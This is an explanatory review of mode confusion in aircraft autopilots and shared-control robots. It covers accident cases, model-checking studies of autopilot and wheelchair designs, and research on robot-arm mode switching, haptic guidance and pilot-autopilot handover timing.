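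But a click for reversions might not have helped either crew. At Amsterdam, the autothrottle was following its normal landing logic with a false height reading, so the system would not have classified the change as abnormal. At San Francisco, the pilot caused the change by moving the thrust levers. To make the click sound in these cases, a designer would have had to identify both changes as dangerous in advance, and could then have removed the danger from the design.

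Many airlines instead require pilots to call out mode changes shown on the annunciator. The Dutch Safety Board noted that Airbus prescribes this for all its aircraft. A callout costs nothing and shows that a pilot has at least read the new mode, but it depends on the pilot noticing the change. The crew of Air Inter 148 did not announce altitude hold, although their company required it, and nothing on flight 1951's voice recorder shows that anyone noticed "RETARD".

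### Alerting crews to low speed instead

Another option is to warn about the result of a mode change rather than the change itself. In 2003 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US group of government and industry representatives, recommended that flight guidance systems tolerate errors or at least alert the crew when the desired mode conflicted with the aircraft's energy state. Rosenkrans describes this as one of the team's measures against mode confusion. An aircraft near the ground with its engines at idle and its speed falling below the target would meet that condition whatever the annunciator showed.

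Paragraph (h) of § 25.1329 now requires the flight guidance system to have a means of avoiding speeds well outside the normal range, and forbids it to guide the aircraft to an unsafe speed. One such protection is a "wake up" function, which engages the autothrust automatically when the speed gets too low.

Speed protection has to stay on in the modes where the crew need it. The 737's landing mode had none, presumably because an aircraft about to touch down has to slow down, and the 777's automatic activation did not operate in "HOLD". An alert that depended only on measured speed would have avoided this problem.

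On flight 1951, the speed box started flashing about nine seconds before the stick shaker began. If a sound had accompanied the flashing, the crew would have had about nine more seconds of audible warning, as long as they later took to select full thrust after the shaker began. The Dutch Safety Board thought that a prompt and correct recovery was still possible when the shaker started, so the extra time could well have been enough. The Board also questioned whether visual signals were sufficient to warn of low speed.

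A low-speed alert would not catch a wrong mode that affected only the aircraft's direction or descent rate, as on Air Inter 148. Aircraft have separate protections for terrain, bank and altitude, each with its own threshold and false alarms. These alerts also come late by design, because they trigger only when the aircraft is already approaching a limit.

### Fewer modes and plainer words

The most ambitious alternative is to redesign the modes. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical path, according to the Boeing research that Rosenkrans described. Boeing's researchers designed a system from scratch with seven. The same seven modes covered climb, cruise, approach, landing, go-around and taxiing. The display described what the aircraft was doing in words such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", and a preview line showed a new target before it took effect.

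Randall Mumaw, Daniel Boorman and L. Ricardo Prada presented an experimental evaluation of the interface at a conference in 2006. In 2008 it was still at the design stage. A simulator trial can compare pilots' performance with an old interface and a new one, but it provides less evidence about what happens when they switch between new and older aircraft for years, as airline pilots would have to.

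Reducing the number of modes also has limits. Giving the same name to two modes that behave differently recreates the problem with "RETARD". A display that described only the aircraft's movement would have shown the crew of flight 1951 that they were descending and slowing down, as they intended, but they needed to know that nothing was controlling the speed.

Other researchers have tried to explain the existing modes better to pilots. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) proposed an "interpreter display" that would translate the annunciator's abbreviations into plainer descriptions of what the automation was doing. His title suggests he no longer expected a complete redesign to reach cockpits soon. In 2020 he also contributed to an evaluation of displays meant to improve crews' awareness of their aircraft's systems and flight path.

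An interpreter is more practical than the seven-mode design because it could be added to existing aircraft without changing how their modes work. It would have to explain the consequences of a mode, not just expand its abbreviation. At 2,000 feet, a message that the throttles were closed for touchdown and the speed was uncontrolled would have been hard to mistake for the descent the crew had selected, if one of them had read it.

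## Can mode confusion be found in a design before it is used?

Designers can find many potential mode confusions in advance if they write down both how the automation works and how they expect pilots to think it works. Otherwise, they have to guess which mode changes need a sound, a clearer label or a redesign.

Since the late 1990s, researchers have used computers to search designs for possible mode confusion. They describe the automation as a state machine, which lists its possible states and the rules by which each event moves it from one state to another. A second, usually simpler, state machine represents the operator's mental model, which the operator uses to predict what the system will do. A program called a model checker runs the two together and tries the events in every possible order. If the two machines ever don't match, it prints the sequence of events that led to the mismatch.

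### A climb that did not stop

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) demonstrated the method on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

One crew was climbing from 2,100 to 5,000 feet in vertical speed mode, with altitude capture armed to level the aircraft off. At about 4,000 feet the captain switched to a mode that holds airspeed during a climb. Three seconds later, altitude capture became active. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode. Altitude capture had disarmed itself when it became active, so the autopilot would no longer level the aircraft off at 5,000 feet.

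As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." It had armed and then disarmed, and the only sign was that "ALT" had disappeared from the annunciator's window for armed modes. The captain pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Riley traced early altitude overshoots in the MD-80 family, which includes the MD-88, to the same side effect of adjusting the vertical speed.

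#### The two state machines

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables. One was the pitch mode, which could be vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold. The other was whether altitude capture was armed. Six events could occur:

- The pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, each of which is a separate event.
- The pilot presses the capture button, which arms altitude capture or disarms it if it is already armed.
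- The aircraft comes near the selected altitude. If altitude capture is armed, it becomes active and is no longer armed.
- The aircraft reaches the selected altitude. If altitude capture is active or armed, altitude hold takes over.

The pilot's model had one variable, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off. Pressing the capture button switches this expectation on or off, and reaching the altitude ends it. Coming near the altitude has no effect, because a pilot could reasonably treat the levelling manoeuvre as a detail. The two machines match as long as this rule holds:

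pilot expects a level-off = (altitude capture is armed) or (altitude capture is active)

The checker took 0.24 seconds to break the rule, in three events.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a level-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| The pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft comes near the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes |
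| The pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

This is the simulator incident without the unnecessary steps. Rushby already knew about the incident, so finding it again showed only that the method could detect a known problem. He learned more by applying the method to a proposed repair.

#### Repairing the design

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Everett Palmer, who had reported the incident, had examined the same logic by hand. They proposed keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft reached the selected altitude. Capture would then stay armed even if the pilot changed the climb rate during the level-off, which would remove the original surprise.

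When Rushby made this change in his model, the checker found a new mismatch. If the pilot selected altitude hold partway through a climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed the capture, but the pilot would still expect it to be armed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other design goals but had not reported this problem. Rushby changed the logic so that altitude hold suspended the capture instead of disarming it.

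The checker then found that pressing the capture button again during the level-off disarmed the capture, yet the aircraft levelled off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage. The combined system could now reach only seven states, and the checker found no mismatch in any of them. However, a button that does nothing in one mode can confuse a pilot in a different way.

Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the capture is armed. He added a light that was on whenever the capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. The checker then found no mismatch after any pilot action. Assuming that the pilot always checks the light is generous, because the captain in the simulator moved the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon to read any display. Only the change to the logic would have protected him.

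Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his model accurately represented the real autopilot, so his analysis shows how the method works but does not establish anything about the MD-88.

### Patterns that tend to confuse

A designer can also look for features that have confused operators before, without having to describe what any pilot believes. Leveson and colleagues listed six categories of these features in 1997, before several of the accidents that illustrate them.

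| Pattern | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | An input or display means different things in different modes | The digits "33" on Air Inter 148's panel could set an angle or a rate of descent |
| Indirect mode change | The automation changes mode without a crew instruction to do so | The autothrottle on Turkish Airlines 1951 entered its landing mode |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The system responds differently in some modes | A push on the Interflug A310's column did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode |
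| Operator authority limit | The system restricts what the operator can do, and the operator may not know whether the limit applies | Air France 447 lost its protection against stalling |
| Unintended side effect | An action has an effect the operator did not anticipate | Adjusting the MD-80's vertical speed erased the altitude target |
| Weak feedback | The displays do not make the system's state clear | The 737 used "RETARD" for two autothrottle modes |

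A design cannot avoid all of these features. For example, an autopilot that never changed mode by itself could not level off at a selected altitude. So the search produces a list of features, some of them harmless, for pilots and engineers to review.

### Searching a flight guidance specification

In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion* (1998), Butler, Miller and colleagues at NASA and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins looked for these patterns in a specification for a business jet's flight guidance system. The specification combined and simplified several real systems.

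The researchers used a theorem prover, a program that constructs logical proofs, to try to prove statements they expected to be false. The parts of the proofs it could not complete were the exceptions they were looking for. For example, they tried to prove that the mode never changed without crew input. One exception was that if the aircraft went too fast with the flight director off, the system switched the flight director on and selected new roll and pitch modes.

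Butler and colleagues also tried to prove that the system never ignored a crew input, which they defined as an input that did not change the mode. One exception was turning the vertical speed wheel when vertical speed mode was already active. This was probably a false alarm, since a pilot who turns the wheel in that mode wants a new rate, not a new mode. They offered their definitions only as simple examples. Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, also analyzed NASA's flight guidance example. They compared three model checkers and found that each had advantages and drawbacks.

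In 2003, Joshi and colleagues searched a later version of the specification for ways of entering roll mode, which pilots never selected directly and which became active when another mode dropped out. They began with 19 known ways and found two more with the tools. People who knew the specification well had missed both, though neither was surprising in retrospect.

Joshi and colleagues also examined the button that switches a pilot's flight director on and off. Switching the flight director off also removed the mode annunciations, unless the autopilot was engaged, the aircraft was going too fast or the other pilot's flight director was on. A pilot could tell whether the other flight director was on only by looking at the other pilot's display. They called this a hidden mode, one that affects how the system responds but does not appear on the pilot's displays. They thought it was probably not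 a significant source of confusion.

A similar dependence mattered ten years later on Asiana 214, when leaving one flight director on kept the autothrottle from returning to its speed mode. The earlier judgment may have been right for the system studied, since the 777 is a different aircraft and the consequence was much worse. But the accident suggests that the importance of a hidden mode depends on what else is connected to the switch, which an analysis of one component may leave out.

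The researchers also proved that any two different combinations of modes in their specification produced different displays. The 737's two "RETARD" modes would fail this check if all the other annunciations were also the same.

### Does the display show enough?

Asaf Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann developed a test of whether an interface gives operators enough information for their task. They model the machine and decide which of its states the operator has to tell apart. They also model what the operator can know from the displays and the manual, and then run the two models together. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, a paper from the University of Bremen, list the three kinds of combined state that the test looks for:

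- In an error state, the operator's model puts the machine in one mode when it is in another.
- In a blocking state, the operator can trigger a mode change that the model does not include.
- In an augmenting state, the model includes a mode change that the machine will not make.

An interface passes if the operator can never reach any of these. It does not have to show everything the machine does, because the designer can combine states whose differences do not matter for the task. The FAA follows similar reasoning in exempting minor internal steps from annunciation.

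The cruise control that Andre and Degani described would fail the test, and its user could compensate only by remembering how it got into its current state. A designer could therefore use the test to find problems that training alone cannot solve. Degani and Heymann also proposed an algorithm that generates an interface and the matching information for the manual.

### A mathematical definition

Bredereke and Lankenau complained that the literature had never defined mode confusion rigorously. They built their own definition from two ideas in computer science. A trace is a sequence of events that a system can perform. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform next. A machine P "refines" a user's model M if:

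traces(P) ⊆ traces(M) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(M)

In plain terms, the machine never does anything the model rules out and always does what the model requires. In their example, a telephone must produce either a ringing tone or a busy tone after someone dials a number, and it must not start ringing itself. A caller who does not know which tone to expect will not be surprised by either.

The definition compares the machine as the user perceives it with what the user expects to perceive. If the perceived behaviour does not refine the expected behaviour, there is an automation surprise. If this remains true when both descriptions include only what matters for safety, there is a mode confusion. Rushby's rule required an exact match, but this definition allows the user to know less than the machine's full behaviour, as long as they know which things are uncertain.

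This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of mode confusion because it includes any surprise that affects safety, even if the user would not describe it in terms of modes. It also describes a machine and a set of beliefs instead of an event, so a pilot could have a mode confusion for an entire career without encountering the sequence that exposes it.

The definition leads to four causes of mode confusion. The user may have wrong knowledge of the machine, leave out something important when simplifying that knowledge, fail to perceive an event, or make a mistake when applying a correct model, such as forgetting the current mode. The A340 captain whose disconnection alarm never sounded is an example of the third cause.

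#### The wheelchair

Bredereke and Lankenau tested their approach on Rolland, a powered wheelchair fitted with sonar and a laser range finder. The user steers with a joystick, but the wheelchair can brake or steer around an obstacle by itself and then return to its original heading. These are indirect mode changes, since the user does not ask for them.

They wrote one description of the software and another of a user's beliefs about it. The user was Axel Lankenau himself, who had driven the wheelchair extensively and seen its source code. His model had four parts: halted, under user control, avoiding an obstacle and steering back. They found three problems.

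| Problem | How they found it | What they did or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The back of the wheelchair swings out in a curve, so it may brake for an obstacle the user cannot see | Writing down what the user can perceive | Add a light that shows when the wheelchair is avoiding an obstacle or steering back |
| Lankenau believed that the steering always straightened when the wheelchair stopped, but it could be turned while stationary | Model checking | Correct his belief |
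| The user can move the joystick again before feeling the effect of the first movement | Model checking | Assume that the system is slow enough for the user's senses to keep up |

The delay was not a serious problem at the wheelchair's speed of 6 km/h, and most people would not call it a mode confusion. The steering error is more interesting because an expert who often used the wheelchair unknowingly held a false belief about it. The error could also affect safety, since a user may need to set the steering before moving off to get around a nearby object.

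After these changes, the tool checked about 100,000 states and proved that no mode confusion remained. The proof applied only to Lankenau's model, and a new user might hold quite different beliefs.

### What the proofs leave out

A mismatch found by a model checker means that a pilot with the assumed beliefs would be wrong after a certain sequence of events. The method does not measure how many pilots hold those beliefs or how often the sequence occurs, so it cannot predict how often the error would happen in service.

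Studies of pilots can help with the first. About half of the pilots Mauro and colleagues tested could not explain a related surprise during a level-off, but this does not show that they held the mental model Rushby assumed.

Rushby argued that designers did not need to know any particular pilot's beliefs, because the aim was to find designs that conflicted with plausible beliefs, such as those suggested by training materials. This argument supports using the method to find faults. If the aircraft would surprise a pilot who believes the manual, someone should change the manual or the aircraft, however rare the event. The argument is weaker when the method finds no conflicts, because that result covers only the beliefs that the researchers thought to include.

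The models also leave out much of the aircraft's physical behaviour. An Airbus A330 crashed on a test flight at Toulouse in 1994 after it unexpectedly switched to altitude capture mode, which lacked the pitch protection that the other modes had. Butler and colleagues noted that finding such an inconsistency would require a model of how the autopilot controls the aircraft in each mode, as well as the rules for changing modes. Adding detail quickly makes a model too large to check. Even for the wheelchair, the researchers had to reduce the range of speeds to three values. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the exhaustive search with simulation to get the advantages of both.

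A pilot may also know the right model but be too busy to recall it, a problem that Rushby said his approach did not address. Other researchers have widened the analysis to include more of the operator's work. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) uses separate models of the person's goals and tasks, the interface, the automation and the environment. *System Theoretic Process Analysis for Identification of Sources of Mode Confusion* (Bishop, Harrington, Leveson and colleagues, 2023) uses a risk analysis method that can also cover organisations.

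### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crews were trying to counter the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. Boeing had added it to make the aircraft handle like the previous 737. After the accidents, Barshi, Degani and colleagues, a group that included NASA researchers, modelled part of the trim system in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*.

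The 737 has a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the electric trim motor when a pilot moves the column against the trim. If the autopilot runs the trim nose-down by mistake, pulling back on the column stops it. But MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the designers disabled the switch when MCAS was active. Although the behaviour followed a fixed rule, a pilot who did not know which system was moving the trim could not predict whether pulling back would stop it.

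The crew of the first aircraft, Lion Air flight 610, did not know that MCAS existed. The captain kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations by countering MCAS with the trim switch on his control wheel. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not use the switch enough to counter it, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Barshi and colleagues argued that modelling the trim system during design could have exposed the conflict and allowed the designers to add an annunciation, an alert or training. This is plausible, because the model is small. But the designers already knew they had disabled the switch, so the analysis would have helped only if someone had also written down that pilots expected the switch to work.

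It would not have removed all of the crew's confusion either. Before MCAS activated, a faulty sensor had already set off the captain's stall warning at take-off, and contradictory alerts had followed. The crew of the second aircraft, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, supposedly knew about MCAS and how to disable it, but still crashed.

### Learning the operator's model

In these analyses, researchers had to write the operator's model from training material, an interview or their own judgment. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a way to generate this model instead. HCPS stands for human-cyber-physical systems, in which people, software and machines interact.

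The method starts with ACT-R, a computer simulation of human thinking based on psychological research. A learning algorithm builds a state machine from the simulated person's behaviour. The software then looks for a strategy that lets the automation meet its goals given that behaviour. If it finds none, the designers refine the model of the person or change what the automation can do. Once they have a strategy, they test it against the full simulation, because the state machine is a simplification.

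This could reduce the risk that designers consider only the beliefs they expect pilots to have. It also adapts the automation to the person, whereas Lankenau had to correct his own beliefs to fit the wheelchair. But a pilot could still misunderstand the automation in a way that the simulated person does not.

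## What has shared-control robotics taken from aviation?

Robotics researchers have mainly borrowed from aviation the general lesson that people need continuous feedback from automation. They have also found independently that their users share some of pilots' problems, such as forgetting which mode is active. In shared control, a person and a machine both act on the same task. Examples include the automated wheelchair Rolland, robot arms for disabled people, and remotely piloted drones.

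### Taking turns or mixing commands

An autopilot normally shares control by switching. Either it flies or the pilot does, and an alarm marks the change. Many robots use blending instead, in which the motors receive a weighted average of the two commands:

u = a × u_human + (1 − a) × u_machine

Here a is the person's share of control, from 0 to 1, and it can change from moment to moment. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a pillar. The operator steers 20 degrees left and the machine steers 20 degrees right, and either turn would miss the pillar. With equal shares, the result is:

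0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0

Suppose an operator steers 20 degrees left to avoid a pillar while the robot's planner steers 20 degrees right. Averaging the two commands sends the robot straight into the pillar. Giving the operator a 70% share turns it only 8 degrees left, which may not be enough to avoid a collision. Trautman (2016) warned in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* that blending can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one.

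Nobody designed the Airbus at Nagoya to blend commands, but the pilots' elevator inputs and the autopilot's trim combined in a similar way.

Blending also makes it hard to decide when an alarm should sound. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, had a robot arm put a peg into a hole whose position the machine knew only approximately. They set the machine's share of control according to its chance of failing. Its share was about 98% at two standard deviations from the expected surface, 84% at one standard deviation, and 50% at the expected surface.

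With this arrangement, the task succeeded with position errors more than five times as large as the robot could tolerate alone. But no point in the decline from 98% to 50% corresponds to a disconnection. The shares also jumped back and forth rapidly when the two commands differed widely near the hole, and the researchers had to add a filter to smooth them. An alarm tied to a threshold might have sounded repeatedly.

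### More movements than the joystick can control

Some robots that do use switching have modes much like an autopilot's. The Kinova JACO is a robot arm that people with limited use of their arms can mount on a wheelchair. Its hand moves along three axes and rotates about three axes, and its gripper opens and closes. The joystick can control only three of these seven movements at once, so the arm needs at least three modes, one to move the hand, one to turn the wrist and one to work the fingers. The same push on the joystick does something different in each mode. The user changes mode with buttons, and a pattern of four lights shows which mode is active.

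Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed three people who used a Kinova robot arm at home every day. All three found changing modes difficult. Basic tasks such as eating took so many movements that the users often left them to their caregivers. They also had trouble remembering which mode the arm was in. Kinova employees said that forgetting the mode could be "a real nightmare".

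To measure how much time mode changes take, the researchers then had six able-bodied people use a similar arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a jar. On average, they spent 17.4% of their time changing modes, counting the whole time the joystick was still before and after each change. They did not get significantly faster over about half an hour and more than 100 changes. This was a short trial with beginners, but one of the daily users had owned the arm for over three years and still complained about the number of movements.

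The buttons accounted for some of the delay. Users had to press two buttons at once to select the finger mode, and could end up in another mode if they released one slightly late. Changing from the wrist mode to the finger mode took 3.2 seconds on average, while changing back took about one second.

Herlant and colleagues explained the delays with psychological research on task switching and cited no work on aviation, so the resemblance to Sarter and Woods's findings on mode awareness is an analogy. When someone forgets the arm's mode, its hand usually moves the wrong way immediately, whereas an aircraft in the wrong mode can appear to behave correctly for a minute or more.

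### Letting the robot choose the mode

As a remedy, Herlant and colleagues tested having the robot change modes by itself, which is one of the features that cause trouble in aircraft. They first asked 15 people to steer a simulated robot around obstacles on a computer screen. The keys moved it horizontally in one mode and vertically in the other. On the three maps, people were in the mode that gave the fastest route 93%, 73% and 91% of the time, so a program could predict fairly well when they would want to change modes.

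Another 13 people tried having the program change modes for them. In one version they could change back freely, and in the other the program returned to the fastest mode after every move. The researchers did not say in advance which trials would include automatic changes, and the first one visibly startled many participants. All but two soon strongly preferred the help. Participants rated automatic switching above manual control overall, although it did not make them significantly faster.

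These results are consistent with the evidence from cockpits. The program knew the goal and mostly changed modes when people would have done so themselves, and correcting a mistake took little more than a keypress. The experiment suggests that people accept an automatic mode change that matches what they were about to do. It is much weaker evidence about changes that conflict with their plans, which were the ones that surprised pilots.

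#### When the robot does not know the goal

A real robot arm often has to work out what its user is reaching for. In *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation*, Gopinath and Argall (2017) had the robot select the mode in which the user's next movement would reveal the most about the goal. For example, if two cups stand side by side, moving the hand sideways gives a clue about which one the user wants but raising it does not, so the robot would select a mode for sideways movement.

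In simulations, the method's success depended heavily on how the robot calculated its confidence in each goal. Gopinath and Argall described the results of a pilot study on a real robotic arm as promising. According to a project poster, *Learning Control Sharing Strategies for Assistive Cyber Physical Systems*, four members of the laboratory changed modes less often and finished sooner with this help.

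A project summary with the same title describes a study of eight people. Having the robot change modes on request helped more when the controls were more limited and the task more complex, and people tended to ask early on. A user who asks for a mode change knows that one is coming, but still has to check which mode the robot has selected, because the most informative mode may not be the quickest one for the task.

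#### Suggestions, language models and fewer modes

A robot can also suggest a control setting to the user. *In Time and Space* (2023) tested a robot arm that suggested useful combinations of movements, with two versions that differed in when the suggestions appeared. Both versions reduced task time, mode changes and perceived workload compared with standard controls. Suggestions could also reduce surprise if the arm waited for the user to accept them.

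*LAMS* (2025) uses a large language model to choose the arm's mode. It argues that Herlant's calculations become impractical for an arm with many joints, a limitation Herlant and colleagues had acknowledged. It also objects that Gopinath and Argall's method depends on recognising the user's intent, which remains difficult. Most other methods need demonstrations or hand-written rules for each task.

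With a language model, designers don't have to write those rules, but the rules are useful for finding mode confusions. Rushby could search an autopilot for them because he could list every event that changed its mode. A language model has no such list, so neither a model checker nor a manual can give the exact conditions under which the arm will change mode. The user would depend more on a clear signal from the arm when it does.

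*Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of mode changes. The user sweeps the gripper round to point it, and the robot arm then moves in that direction. In a three-task study that compared these controls with ordinary mode switching and a learning-based method, they cut completion times by 31%, pauses by 41% and mode switches by 33%. Boeing's researchers had a similar aim when they designed an autopilot with seven modes. This approach gives users fewer chances to lose track of the mode, but it does not help them recognise the changes that remain.

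### A state the user cannot see

A blended system can confuse its user even if it has no modes to select. In the version called shared autonomy, the robot has a list of possible goals. It estimates from the joystick movements which goal the user intends, and moves according to that estimate.

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, showed that evidence for a goal can build up without limit. Suppose each second of pushing towards a cup adds one unit of evidence for the cup. After a minute, a user who decides to reach for a plate instead has to push towards the plate for about another minute before the robot favours it. Aronson and Short suggested letting old evidence fade:

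new evidence = k × old evidence + latest input

If k is 0.8 and each second still adds one unit, the total never exceeds five, so the user can reverse the robot's estimate in about four seconds. This proposal came from mathematical analysis, and testing with users was left to later work.

Using a shared-control robot has been compared to controlling a car's speed only through its cruise control. The comparison fits the history of mode confusion well because the same push on the joystick can have different effects, depending on earlier inputs that the user may not remember and the robot does not display.

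### Feeling the machine's command

Haptic shared control makes the machine's command something the operator can feel. The person and the machine push on the same joystick or steering wheel, and its position controls the robot or vehicle. The machine's push usually works like a spring:

force = stiffness × (machine's preferred position − actual position)

The operator feels a gentle nudge when the stiffness is low. If the stiffness is high enough, the operator cannot move the control away from the machine's position, and the machine is in effect an autopilot. In Owan and colleagues' experiment, the stiffness rose with the machine's confidence, from 10 to 75 newtons per metre. An operator holding the control 30 millimetres from the machine's path would feel a force of 0.3 to 2.25 newtons.

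Abbink, Mulder and Boer reviewed this approach in *Haptic shared control* (2011). They observed that designers usually manage a handover in a crisis by sounding an alert to tell people they have just been given full control. With shared control, authority could shift gradually and the operator would feel it shift, so there would be no sudden switch for an alarm to announce.

This argument draws directly on aviation. Abbink and colleagues cited Curry and his colleague Earl Wiener, who later surveyed Boeing 757 pilots, on whether a function should be automated at all. They also cited Charles Billings's 1997 book on aviation automation for the principles that people should remain in control and receive enough information about what the automation is doing.

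In one design, the pilot handles the automation the way a rider handles a horse. With loose reins, the automation has most of the authority. A firm, sustained input tightens the reins and gives the pilot most of the authority. The pilot is still switching between two settings, but does so by pushing harder, which pilots have tended to do anyway when an autopilot took them the wrong way.

#### What the experiments found

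Most of the evidence comes from driving. In a 2005 study by Griffiths and Gillespie, a steering wheel that guided drivers along their lane improved lane-following by at least 30% and reduced visual demand by about 29%. In later simulator work, the wheel became easier to turn away from obstacles that appeared suddenly. Drivers crashed less often and reacted at least 100 milliseconds sooner than without help.

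The machine's forces become a problem when they push away from where the person wants to go. When Griffiths and Gillespie put objects in the middle of the lane, drivers with the guiding wheel worked harder and hit more objects than drivers without it, because the wheel kept pulling them back to the centre.

Weakening the spring reduces this conflict but also reduces the help. Abbink and his collaborators instead made the machine switch its target to the next lane when the driver pushed hard enough. Drivers felt as though they were pushing the car over a small hill, and they kept the benefits of the guidance. The automation still changed its target, but the driver caused the change and could feel it through the wheel.

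Abbink and colleagues acknowledged large gaps in the evidence. Studies usually compared haptic guidance with unaided control, not with ordinary automation, and often assumed that the machine was always right. Abbink and colleagues expected people to notice errors more easily through forces than through simple on-off alerts, but nobody had shown this. They also found little evidence about long-term use.

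Pilots can feel a force from the controls only when their hands are on them. The copilot of Pan Am 115 was working on a clipboard, and the captain of the Air France A340 was putting away a meal tray. Haptic control might replace the alarm for a pilot who is already steering, but not for one who has left the flying to the autopilot.

A pilot who feels a control move can still misunderstand why. On Turkish Airlines 1951, a pilot with a hand on the thrust levers could have felt them move back, but the crew wanted idle thrust at the time.

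### Does disagreement come before mode confusion?

Trautman argued that blending a person's commands with a machine's is almost certain to cause unnecessary disagreement when either has more than one reasonable course of action. At best, he wrote, the operator experiences an "autonomy surprise", which he equated with mode confusion among pilots, and at worst the robot crashes. He cited one source for the aviation term and based his argument on probability theory, not on studies of pilots or accidents.

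His alternative, generalised shared control, considers several possible futures for the operator, the robot and the obstacles, and chooses the combination that is most likely overall. Suppose the robot has to pass an obstacle, and the operator's inputs suggest an 80% chance that they want to go left. The robot's own planner slightly prefers the right, by 60% to 40%. A blend of the two favourites could steer into the obstacle. If mismatched pairs have almost no chance, the calculation is:

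- both go left: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- both go right: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The robot goes left, as the operator probably wanted, and gives up only a slight preference. Trautman (2017), in *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock*, later made the calculation more efficient by discarding most of the combinations.

The 2016 examples are thought experiments. Trautman also reported proofs that his method is optimal, but they apply to a probability model that designers have to approximate. An earlier version did well in real crowds, but that robot had no human operator.

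The link between disagreement and mode confusion is weaker than the case against blending. Disagreement is a conflict between what the person and the machine are doing, while mode confusion is the person's mistaken belief about the machine's mode. Earlier accidents and incidents show that either can occur without the other.

| | Crew knew the automation's state | Crew did not know it |
|---|---|---|
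| Crew and automation acted together | Routine flight | Turkish Airlines 1951, while the crew wanted idle thrust |
| Crew and automation opposed each other | American Airlines MD-11, 1996 | Interflug A310 at Moscow, 1991 |

The Interflug flight fits Trautman's order, because the captain disagreed with the climb before he wrongly believed that he had disconnected the autopilot. On Turkish Airlines 1951, confusion came first, and conflict emerged only when the crew needed power. If the pilots of Air Inter 148 mistook the active mode, they were confused but apparently never disagreed with the autopilot.

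Woods and Sarter had found that crews usually discovered a mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour. A crew therefore often learns that it was confused through a disagreement with the automation, and a system that checks only whether the two sides' current commands agree would miss the dangerous period before that. Trautman's method also predicts what the operator will do later, so in principle it could have caught the conflict on flight 1951, but only by predicting that the crew would soon want to stop slowing down.

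His method can also create a new surprise. In one of his examples, a startled driver jerks the steering wheel although the automation has the car under control. The method ignores the steering input because it assigns zero probability to a path into oncoming traffic. That may be the safest response, but the driver will find that the wheel does not work and may not know why.

### Timing a takeover by the control that remains

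Aviation researchers have also adopted shared control themselves. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, addressed the problem of an autopilot that disconnects only when it can no longer cope. They cited the NTSB's report on American Eagle 4184 among their evidence that late, abrupt handovers can contribute to accidents. Their main concept, "capacity for maneuver", comes from work on resilience by David Woods, the co-author of the studies of mode awareness. For a control surface or other actuator, it is the share of its range that remains unused:

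c = 1 − |u| / u_max

Here u is the current command and u_max is the limit. An autopilot using 60% of its range has 40% left. Comair 3272's autopilot was at its limit, with no range left, just before it disconnected. The FAA's "bark before bite" guidance relies on much the same idea.

#### Handing over before the limit

In the first of two designs, the pilot takes over when the margin begins to change unusually fast, about three standard deviations from its normal rate. Eraslan and colleagues tested three takeover timings on each of 15 people, including one airline pilot. Participants watched a laptop while an autopilot kept a ball inside a moving circle. A simulated fault then made the aircraft respond differently, and a sound signaled that they should take over with a joystick.

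| When the sound came | Delay after the fault | Tracking error | Rise in error around the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 5.5 s | 383 | 216 |
| Immediately | 0 s | 354 | 82 |
| When the margin signalled trouble | 1.1 s | 348 | 26 |

All three takeovers had lower tracking error than the autopilot alone, which had an error of 478. The small difference in tracking error between the immediate and margin-based sounds was not significant, but the margin-based handover was much smoother. In a test with a milder fault, the margin-based sound came 6.2 seconds after the fault and its handover was no longer smoother, although only three people took part.

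This experiment tested when to sound an alarm under almost ideal conditions. The participants had practised, knew what the sound meant and had nothing else to do, and they responded in about a second. The pilots of Air France 447 also responded almost at once, but then made the wrong inputs. The trigger reacts to sudden changes, so it might miss a margin that shrinks slowly as ice builds up. A fixed limit on the remaining margin, which is closer to the FAA's approach, would cover that case better.

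#### Keeping the autopilot on

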